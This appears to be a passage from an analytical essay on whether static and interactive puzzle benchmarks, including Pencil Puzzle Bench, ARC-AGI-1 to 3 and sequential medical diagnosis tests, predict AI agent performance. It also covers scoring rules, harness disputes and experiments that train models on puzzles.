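Interaction can also make a problem easier if the environment gives the solver feedback on its mistakes. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 grid puzzles of 20 kinds. One kind is Hitori, in which the solver shades cells until no number repeats among the unshaded cells in any row or column. Shaded cells may not share an edge, and the unshaded cells must stay connected.

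In one version of the test, the model sees the puzzle and writes the complete list of moves. In the other, it can make a few moves at a time, check the board and start again. The checker identifies any broken rule, for example by reporting that two shaded cells are adjacent. Both versions give the model all the facts at the start, and the interactive one adds feedback.

Most models attempted more puzzles in the first version than in the second. The table includes only puzzles that the model attempted in both.

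| Model | Puzzles | One attempt | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning effort | 84 | 20.2% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 84 | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 30 | 0% | 30.0% |

With extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it answers, Claude Opus 4.6 solved seven more puzzles than GPT-5.2 in one attempt, but 19 fewer once both could check their moves. The seven-puzzle difference could easily be chance. Someone who chose between them by the one-attempt score would have picked the weaker model for interactive solving.

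Technical failures may have contributed to the reversal. At the highest effort, 35% of GPT-5.2's one-attempt requests on the full set failed before returning an answer, each after running for one to four hours. Waugh suspects a server time limit. Solving a puzzle in many short requests could avoid such a limit. But interactive runs also failed often, including half of Claude's on one set of puzzles, so it isn't clear which model the failures hurt more.

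Interaction didn't help every model. GPT-5.2 with no reasoning solved one of the 300 puzzles in one attempt and none of 30 with checking. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, without extended thinking, both scored 0.3% in one attempt, but with checking Opus 4.5 solved one puzzle in 30 and Opus 4.6 solved nine. A test can fail to show a large difference between two models when both score near zero, just as it can when both score near the maximum.

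Waugh lists scores in both versions for the 15 best entries, some of which are the same model with different settings. The rank correlation between the two versions is only about 0.42, even though both use the same kinds of puzzles. Most of the disagreement comes from five Claude entries not marked as using extended thinking, which score almost nothing in one attempt and 17% to 37% with checking. Without those five, the correlation is about 0.91.

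That is encouraging for puzzle tests, because most leading models now reason at length before answering. But it is a favorable case, because the two versions use the same kinds of puzzle, several of the ten remaining entries are the same model at different effort levels, and dropping five entries after seeing the results makes a high correlation easier to find.

### When feedback helps

The checker in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* is accurate, shows exactly what is wrong, and lets the solver start again without penalty. An agent fixing a program often has a similar checker, but the agent handling the airline refund doesn't.

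*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) collects 122 text adventure games whose feedback varies in this way. The player types short commands and reads what happens. In the household games from one collection, ALFWorld, every failed command returns only the message that nothing happened. The player can hold only one object at a time but is never told so. Even the best models would pick up one object, fail to pick up the one they needed, and not work out that they had to put the first one down.

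These household games need only about six steps on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still averaged 75% on them, compared with 82% on a set of science games that need about 42 steps but explain why a command failed. Although only the science games give points for partial progress, the comparison suggests that the number of steps isn't the only thing that makes an agent task hard.

*TALES* also includes a version of Simon Says in which the model receives a list of commands at the start and has to repeat them in order, one per turn. The task requires almost no reasoning, but across models, scores on it had a correlation of 0.83 with progress in the other games. Some of this correlation probably comes from pooling weak and strong models, but many agents may have lacked a skill as basic as keeping their place in a long list. A logic puzzle that the model answers all at once wouldn't measure that skill.

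### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known debate about the format of puzzle tests began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

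The models had to write out every move. They did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to reason less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The Apple researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. He argued that the test had measured how much a model can write, and that models sometimes wrote that they were cutting a list short. He also pointed out that models had failed some of the larger river-crossing puzzles because those puzzles had no solution. When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they could write one. Lawsen later said that the reply had started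 as a joke and contained mistakes.

The objection about length holds for the largest towers but not for the smaller ones where models first failed. If each move takes around ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a solution for 15 disks takes more than 300,000 tokens, and the models could use only 64,000. A solution for ten disks takes only about 10,000, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing at that size.

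Compounding errors are a more plausible explanation for those failures. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would complete a five-disk puzzle 73% of the time and a ten-disk puzzle about 0.003% of the time, so a sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost track of the method. Compounding errors don't explain why the models reasoned less, though.

Later experiments that changed the form of the puzzles had mixed results. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) had models solve the Tower of Hanoi in smaller stages, which should have removed the problem of length. The models still struggled at around eight disks, but they succeeded on solvable river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers.

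Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further with the Tower of Hanoi, solving a 20-disk puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system gave the model the procedure, asked for one move at a time, and sampled each move repeatedly until one answer led the others by enough votes. This voting lowered the error rate per move enough for the whole sequence to succeed.

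The same puzzle can make a model look incapable or nearly perfect, depending on the setup around it. Listing the moves tests whether the model can follow a procedure without slipping, while writing a program tests whether it knows the procedure, which is in many programming textbooks. A company that lets its agents run code would learn more from the programming version, but listing the moves is more relevant to work that an agent can't hand over to a program.

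### Medical diagnosis, one question at a time

In medicine, the equivalent of a logic puzzle is a written case that gives the symptoms, examination findings and test results, followed by a question about the diagnosis. But a physician with a new patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 paper from Microsoft, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into encounters in which the model has to make these decisions.

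The solver, a physician or an AI system, begins with a short summary of the case and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the complete case and reveals a finding only if the solver asks for it. The test also estimates the cost of the chosen investigations, so ordering everything to reconstruct the full case raises the solver's total.

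Microsoft published new results in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, was right in about 83% of the difficult cases, while physicians who could look things up were right in about 36%, according to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article about the study. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

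The physicians' scores may also have depended on their tools. In June 2025, King and Nori reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that an earlier version of the system got up to 85% of the difficult cases right, more than four times the rate of physicians who weren't allowed to use search engines or other references. Those physicians can't have scored much above 21%, so access to references may account for much of the rise to 36%, although the two groups of physicians could also have differed.

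MAI-DxO is a harness in which a single language model plays five roles. One role keeps a ranked list of three possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth tracks costs, and a fifth checks that the reasoning is consistent. DoNews describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation with several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

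A single case can exaggerate how much the roles contribute. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 diagnosed about 79% of cases correctly without them. With the roles, it got 80% right while spending much less on tests, or about 85% while spending nearly as much as it had alone. The model already had most of the ability to gather evidence and reach a diagnosis.

Scores on more complete cases are also high, but they come from different cases and models. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study that gave 21 models 29 standard cases in stages, without requiring them to choose what to find out next. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they were poor at listing the diagnoses that were still possible at earlier stages. Physicians need a good list to decide which test to order, though a reader who will soon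 receive every test result can do without one.

In another study, researchers gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients. It reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The lead is much smaller than MAI-DxO's, but the two studies used different patients, models and standards for a correct answer, so the comparison doesn't show that AI has a greater advantage when it has to choose the questions.

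In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Johri and colleagues made a closer comparison by presenting cases both as written summaries and as conversations with a simulated patient. Without multiple-choice options, GPT-4 diagnosed about 49% of cases correctly from the summaries but only 26% from the conversations. As in GSM-Agent, the model lost a large share of its score when it had to collect the facts. Current systems probably lose less, given MAI-DxO's results.

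The Gatekeeper is also an unusually good source of facts, because it has the whole case and answers direct questions accurately. Real patients forget symptoms or describe them badly, which also matters when they consult a chatbot alone. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft plans to have real patients talk to the system in a study with a US medical center.

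## The ARC-AGI tests from 2019 to 2026

The ARC-AGI tests also went from static to interactive, but over seven years instead of within a single study. The first version, from 2019, consists of grid puzzles, and the third, from March 2026, consists of games. All versions have abstract content. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, publishes scores for most leading models, so readers can check whether models that did well on the puzzles also did well on the games.

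### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version, ARC-AGI-1, alongside the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and objected to measuring it by skill at particular tasks, because a developer with enough training data can make a system highly skilled at almost any task. If two people play a card game equally well, but one learned it in ten games and the other needed ten thousand, they would get the same score on a test of skill, even though the first is the better learner.

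*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, likewise defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

Testing this requires tasks that nobody has practiced and that need very little knowledge. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a small invented puzzle of this kind, in which dots are black cells, G is green and R is red:

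```
Example 1            Example 2             Test
input     output     input      output     input
.....     .....      GGGG..     GGGG..     ..GGGG
.GGG.     .GGG.      G..G..     GRRG..     ..G..G
.G.G.     .GRG.      GGGG..     GGGG..     ..G..G
.GGG.     .GGG.      ......     ......     ..GGGG
.....     .....      ...G.G     ...G.G     G.....
                     ...GGG     ...GGG     GGG...
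```

One rule that fits both examples is that black cells turn red if green completely encloses them. The first example alone might suggest that the middle cell of the grid turns red, but the red cells in the second example are near the top left corner. The second example also rules out the idea that any black cell with green on at least three sides turns red, because the black cell inside its green U has green on three sides and stays black. In the test grid, green encloses four black cells, so those four turn red and everything else stays the same.

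The solver of this ARC puzzle has to come up with the rule without being told that it involves enclosure, whereas in a knights-and-knaves puzzle the solver knows the rules and deduces what follows from them.

### What the first two versions signaled

In 2020, 913 teams entered the first ARC-AGI competition. The winning program solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Language models did much worse. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), put GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

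ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles need more steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds to solve one instead of 30. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, and in December 2025 ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

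When ARC Prize (2026) launched the third version, it wrote that the earlier versions had "predicted and tracked" major breakthroughs, from reasoning models to coding agents. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark of its time to pinpoint when reasoning arrived in leading models, and it links progress on ARC-AGI-2 to the success of coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex.

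From 2020 to 2024, language models grew far larger and did better on most tests, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose. Those scores jumped when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The test evidently measured something that models did not gain from size alone.

Other tests also showed the change. Three months before the o3 result, o1-preview was already far ahead of earlier models on the disguised Blocksworld problems, and ZebraLogic later showed a similar gap.

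The claim that ARC-AGI tracked advances in AI is also easier to defend than the claim that it predicted them. The ARC-AGI-1 score jumped with one of the first reasoning models, not before it. ARC-AGI-2 scores were still low when coding agents took off, so a company that waited for a high score before trying one would have waited too long. The paper dates these advances to between late 2024 and late 2025, but in December 2025 the best commercial model still failed more than 60% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

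A bigger problem is that the evidence comes from one series of tests and one transition. Developers were working on reasoning and coding at the same time, so the two could have improved together without either depending on the other. The claim is also about when models in general improved, so it doesn't show that, of two models released in the same month, the one that solves more grids will be the better coding agent.

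### Signs of practice in the training data

ARC Prize keeps its official test puzzles private, which makes it hard for a model to memorize the answers. But the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer can still gain an advantage by having a model invent puzzles in the same format, solve them and train on the reasoning behind solutions that pass an automatic check. After millions of such puzzles, a new one will rarely be very different from everything the model has practiced. The model then has less to learn during a test that is supposed to measure learning.

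The foundation believes something like this happened with both static versions, deliberately or by accident. Its evidence comes from a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and Gemini's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the colors ARC-AGI assigns to those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any color code, so Gemini must have learned the code in training.

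This is good evidence that the training data included ARC-AGI material, but it does not show how much the material helped. The public puzzles have been online for years, so a model could learn the color code without practicing on millions of imitation puzzles. The possibility of such practice still weakens the case for ARC-AGI-2 as a predictor, because if some of the rise in scores came from practice with grids, there is no reason to expect those gains to carry over to fixing software.

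### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. It takes one action per turn and sees what changes. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the agent should have learned earlier.

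The foundation wants to test four abilities: exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. A public game code-named cd82 requires all four. One key rotates a bucket, another applies paint, and the player has to recreate a pattern shown in the top left corner. The player must first press keys to see what they do (exploration) and work out that the bucket's direction determines where the paint goes (modeling). It must also realize that the pattern in the corner is the target (goal-setting), then choose a sequence of key presses that reproduces it (planning and execution).

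ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had observed what both keys did in one game by its sixth action, but it never combined the two facts, and it scored 0% on the game.

The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. As one check, they looked at whether a single program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

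There are 135 games in three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Demonstrating the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | Official scores for commercial models |
| Private | 55 | The annual competition |

The public games are easier, and anyone can study them, so scores on them prove little. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying the moves of human players. In July 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reported public-set scores of 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score on the semi-private set was 7.8% at the time.

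ARC Prize also writes that humans score 100%. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified for the test if at least two of them finished every level. The figure therefore means that some people can finish each game, not that a typical person can. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

### How the scoring works

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes, because Chollet's definition is about efficiency. Let h be the human baseline for a level, which is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it. Let a be the number of actions the agent took. The agent's score for a completed level is

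min(1.15, h/a)²

and its score for an unfinished level is zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The final score is the average over all the games.

Here is an invented example for a game with six levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
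| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3.78. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 21, gives 0.18, so the agent scores 18% for a game in which it completed four of six levels. Squaring accounts for much of the low score, since an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns a quarter of the credit. The official test stops an agent that takes five times as many.

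The limit of 1.15 gives an agent some credit for beating the baseline without letting one lucky shortcut dominate the score. The paper's text caps a level's score at 115%, but the printed formula squares the 1.15, which would allow 132%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/21, or 48%, in the example.

The score depends only on actions in the game, so an agent can think for an hour before pressing a key without losing points. The test therefore measures how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computing power it uses.

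### Scores during 2026

When the test launched in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. GPT-5.5 came out soon afterwards and scored 0.43%, although it solved about 85% of ARC-AGI-2. Apparently, a model could do very well on static puzzles and still fail almost completely when it had to explore.

Under the formula, if every game had six levels, an agent would score 0.43% by matching the human baseline on the first level of five games and completing no other levels in any of the 55 games.

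ARC Prize studied 160 records of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the public games to find out why they failed. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with written solutions, and a person checked the findings. The most common failure was the one in cd82, where the model identified what an action did but not what it was useful for. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they won a level by accident and kept the wrong theory. In one game, Opus wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. It still won the first level, but it never recovered on the second.

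Scores then rose quickly. The table separates them by set and by the two kinds of harness that ARC Prize now uses. The standard harness is the same for every model, while a provider's harness uses memory features that the model's developer offers to its customers.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Semi-private, standard | Semi-private, provider's | Public, standard | Public, provider's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
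| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% | – | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, run with its provider's harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra also kept unusually compact notes, with its own shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules and the next few moves.

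The annual competition has different rules. Entrants can't use the internet or commercial models, and they must publish their code to win a prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results, which the foundation announced on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams also passed 85%. The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody claimed its $700,000 grand prize. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

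These entries show how much a system built for the test can raise a weaker model's score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% and 75.56% in the rankings published during the two contests, using an open model compressed to run on limited hardware. On ARC-AGI-3, each agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any code worth reusing. Frieder attributes the scores to the combination of many such choices. A company choosing a general-purpose agent can learn little about the underlying model from these scores, because so much of the work went into preparing for this one test.

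### How the harness lowered early scores

A few days after Claude Opus 5 set its record, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to two features of the standard harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its earlier moves and the brief notes beside them, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 screens, and by its hundredth action a model no longer had access to how it had solved the first level.

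OpenAI changed both features. It kept the private reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the two changes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

With reasoning turned off, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in the provider's. Most of that gain probably came from better handling of the history, since the model should have had little private reasoning to lose.

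The harness may also explain some of the failures that ARC Prize found in the spring. GPT-5.5 often had the right idea about a game but kept returning to other theories. ARC Prize concluded that the model had trouble turning its observations into a single theory. But a model that can't see why it favored an idea a few turns earlier might behave the same way.

Even with both settings changed, Sol scored below OpenAI's own estimate for the average human tester, so the harness was not the whole problem. The models themselves also improved, with the best score from an OpenAI model in the standard harness rising from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. A widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% exaggerated this improvement. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that these scores come from different harnesses.

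OpenAI's result led to a similar mix-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the easier public set with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private set. In the standard harness, Sol's semi-private score was a little under 60% of its public score. If the same ratio held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private set, behind Opus 5.

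### Which harness is fairer

ARC Prize argues for testing every model with the same minimal harness. Before launch, it hired researchers to build specialized harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The model could therefore read the screens and play when it had the right help, but that help didn't carry over to every unfamiliar game. The foundation wants to measure a model's own ability to adapt, not the skill of the people who built its harness. It also argues that a future AGI shouldn't need special assistance and that a shared setup makes comparisons fair.

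OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and to summarize long conversations, and customers use them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI argues that a harness that removes these features tests a product nobody uses. The two settings also contain no hints about the games, unlike a harness designed for those games.

Chollet largely accepted this distinction. In a response reported by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. ARC Prize has since begun publishing both scores.

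The standard harness may not have been neutral. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. Even with identical software, a model that writes everything important in its visible notes loses less than one that relies on private reasoning.

For a company choosing an agent, the provider's harness is usually the better guide, because the company will probably use the same memory features. The standard harness better shows how well a model can manage with very little support. The two harnesses can rank models differently. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by about two points when each model uses its provider's harness. The second gap is small because the test is close to saturation when models have their usual memory features.

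### Static and interactive scores compared

By late 2026 enough models had taken both tests to compare the results directly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists nine models from October 7 to November 17 with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (static) | ARC-AGI-3 (interactive) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
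| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.4% |

The rank correlation between the nine models' static and interactive scores is 0.88. All nine appeared within six weeks, so the result doesn't come from mixing old and new models. When both tests use abstract content, static scores can be a good guide to interactive ones.

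However, most of the correlation comes from the gap between the four strongest models and the other five. Among those five, the rank correlation is only 0.3, and their interactive scores are so low that solving a few levels by luck could change their order. The top four are in the same order on both tests, but the interactive scores appear to be each model's best result from either harness. With the standard harness alone, Claude Fable 5.2 would move ahead of GPT-6.2.

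The gap between two models' static scores is also a poor guide to the gap between their game scores. Gemini 4 Argon is less than ten points ahead of Inkling 2 Small on ARC-AGI-2 but 95 points ahead on ARC-AGI-3. Even Argon's standard score of 49.8% is far above Inkling's. GPT-5.5's scores of 85% and 0.43% in the spring were compatible with a real link between the two tests, because a model may need to be very good at the static puzzles before it makes much progress in the games.

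### What the games leave out

The refund example differed from the islanders' puzzle in both form and content, whereas ARC-AGI-3 differs from it only in form. The agent has to find things out, act and recover from mistakes, but it has no policy to read or customer to question. Background knowledge doesn't help, because the designers excluded it. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and a narrow format, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

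Mistakes also matter less in the games, because a player can restart a level, and some games have an undo button. Unlike the agent in the refund case, an agent playing these games has to discover its goal and doesn't need permission to act.

In its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize predicts that agents facing unfamiliar websites and office software will often fail in the same ways these models failed in the games. That is plausible for tools that nobody has explained to the agent, but ARC Prize gives no data from real work. Other agent scores suggest that results on the games are a weak guide to performance on other tasks. GPT-5 scored 96.7% on τ²-Bench Telecom in 2025, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 scored only 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3 when that benchmark launched. A model apparently didn't need to be good at these games to handle telecom support, where the instructions are in writing and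 the customer can answer questions.

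## Experiments that train on puzzles or allow more reasoning

Comparing different models can't show whether skill at puzzles makes a model a better agent, because developers usually improve both at once. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking a single model and either training it on puzzles, to see whether it improves on other tasks, or letting it reason for longer without further training. If a single ability underlies performance on both puzzles and agent tasks, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world, training on puzzles should also make the model a better agent.

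Even if training on puzzles doesn't improve performance on real-world agent tasks, puzzle scores could still be good predictors of that performance. Similarly, an eye chart can identify people who shouldn't drive, even though memorizing its letters doesn't improve anyone's driving.

### How models learn from puzzles

Most of these studies use reinforcement learning with automatic checking. The model attempts each puzzle several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to respond as it did in its successful attempts. A common version, GRPO, weights each attempt by subtracting the puzzle's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the puzzle's rewards. For example, if 4 of 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each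 right attempt then gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about -0.6. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that puzzle.

A program can generate and mark as many puzzles as the training needs. Often it could solve them too, so the purpose is to improve the model's reasoning rather than to get the answers. *RLVE* (2025), which presents 400 training environments of this kind, gives the example of sorting a list. Working through the sort itself may teach a model to break a problem into parts, check its work and go back when something is wrong.

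### Gains on other puzzles and on mathematics

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to seven islanders. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight islanders rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight islanders, more than in any training puzzle, its accuracy rose from 1% to 67%.

The model also improved by 125% on the AIME mathematics competition and by 38% on the easier AMC. These are relative gains, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as 125%. The study did not give a second model the same amount of training on something else. The puzzles may have taught the model logic, or the training may just have taught it to work more carefully, since its answers became about four times as long. Longer answers alone probably don't explain the gains, because in another of the study's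 runs the answers kept getting longer without becoming more accurate.

Other puzzles had smaller effects. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports training a model on seven types of puzzle separately. Before this training, the model averaged 44.5% on a set of mathematics tests. Training on nonograms, in which the solver shades a grid to match number clues, raised the average to 46.8%. Knights and knaves puzzles raised it by 1.2 points, and zebra puzzles, the type used in ZebraLogic, lowered it by about half a point.

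Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, found much larger effects with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on games raised its algebra score from 24% to 46%, although it hardly improved the model's play. In a related experiment, the model's score on a game left out of training rose only from 0% to 3%. Better play can't easily explain the gain in algebra. The training also rewarded answers in the required format, so the model may have gained partly by learning to format its answers correctly. Training on either games or algebra slightly lowered its score on ARC puzzles.

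The gains from training also depend on the model. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained on generated mathematics problems instead, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on the MATH test, but a Llama model of the same size gained only 1.1. Most of the puzzle-training studies used Qwen models, so their results may not hold for other models.

*SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 33,000 puzzles of 35 types. The model's score rose from 1.6% to 52.9% on new puzzles of the same types, and from 68.6% to 82.0% on MATH 500. But Qwen's own instruction-trained version scored 82.2% on MATH 500 without the puzzles. The puzzle-trained model scored higher than that version on the 2024 AIME, with 19.6% against 10.0%.

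### Comparisons with equal training

A fairer test is to give two copies of a model the same amount of training but include puzzles for only one. Liu, Fan and colleagues did this with their 32-billion-parameter base model, training both copies on mathematics and coding problems and adding puzzles for one. *Enigmata* (2025), from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, describes a similar comparison with Seed1.5-Thinking, which has 200 billion parameters but uses only 20 billion at a time. The researchers added 20,000 puzzles to the model's usual training data and trained it for a comparable number of steps.

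| Study | Test | Without puzzles | With puzzles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynLogic | BBEH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 18.5 | 28.6 | 10.1 |
| SynLogic | KOR-Bench (puzzles with new rules) | 58.6 | 65.0 | 6.4 |
| SynLogic | GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.2 | 57.5 | 2.3 |
| SynLogic | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 34.5 | 35.8 | 1.3 |
| SynLogic | LiveCodeBench (short programs) | 39.5 | 40.7 | 1.2 |
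| Enigmata | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 74.0 | 75.9 | 1.9 |
| Enigmata | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 86.7 | 87.5 | 0.8 |
| Enigmata | GPQA Diamond (science) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 0.8 |
| Enigmata | BeyondAIME (harder mathematics) | 48.0 | 48.4 | 0.4 |

Training on puzzles raised scores most on other puzzles, partly because SynLogic borrowed some of its puzzle types from BBEH and KOR-Bench. The gains in mathematics, science and coding are much smaller. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 1.3 points is less than half a problem. All seven of these gains are positive, which is somewhat reassuring, but they come from only two pairs of training runs, and one lucky run could raise several scores at once.

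When the number of training steps is fixed, adding puzzles means less training on mathematics and coding. The SynLogic model did no worse at either, so puzzles may replace some of that training. Alternatively, the model may have had little left to gain from more of it.

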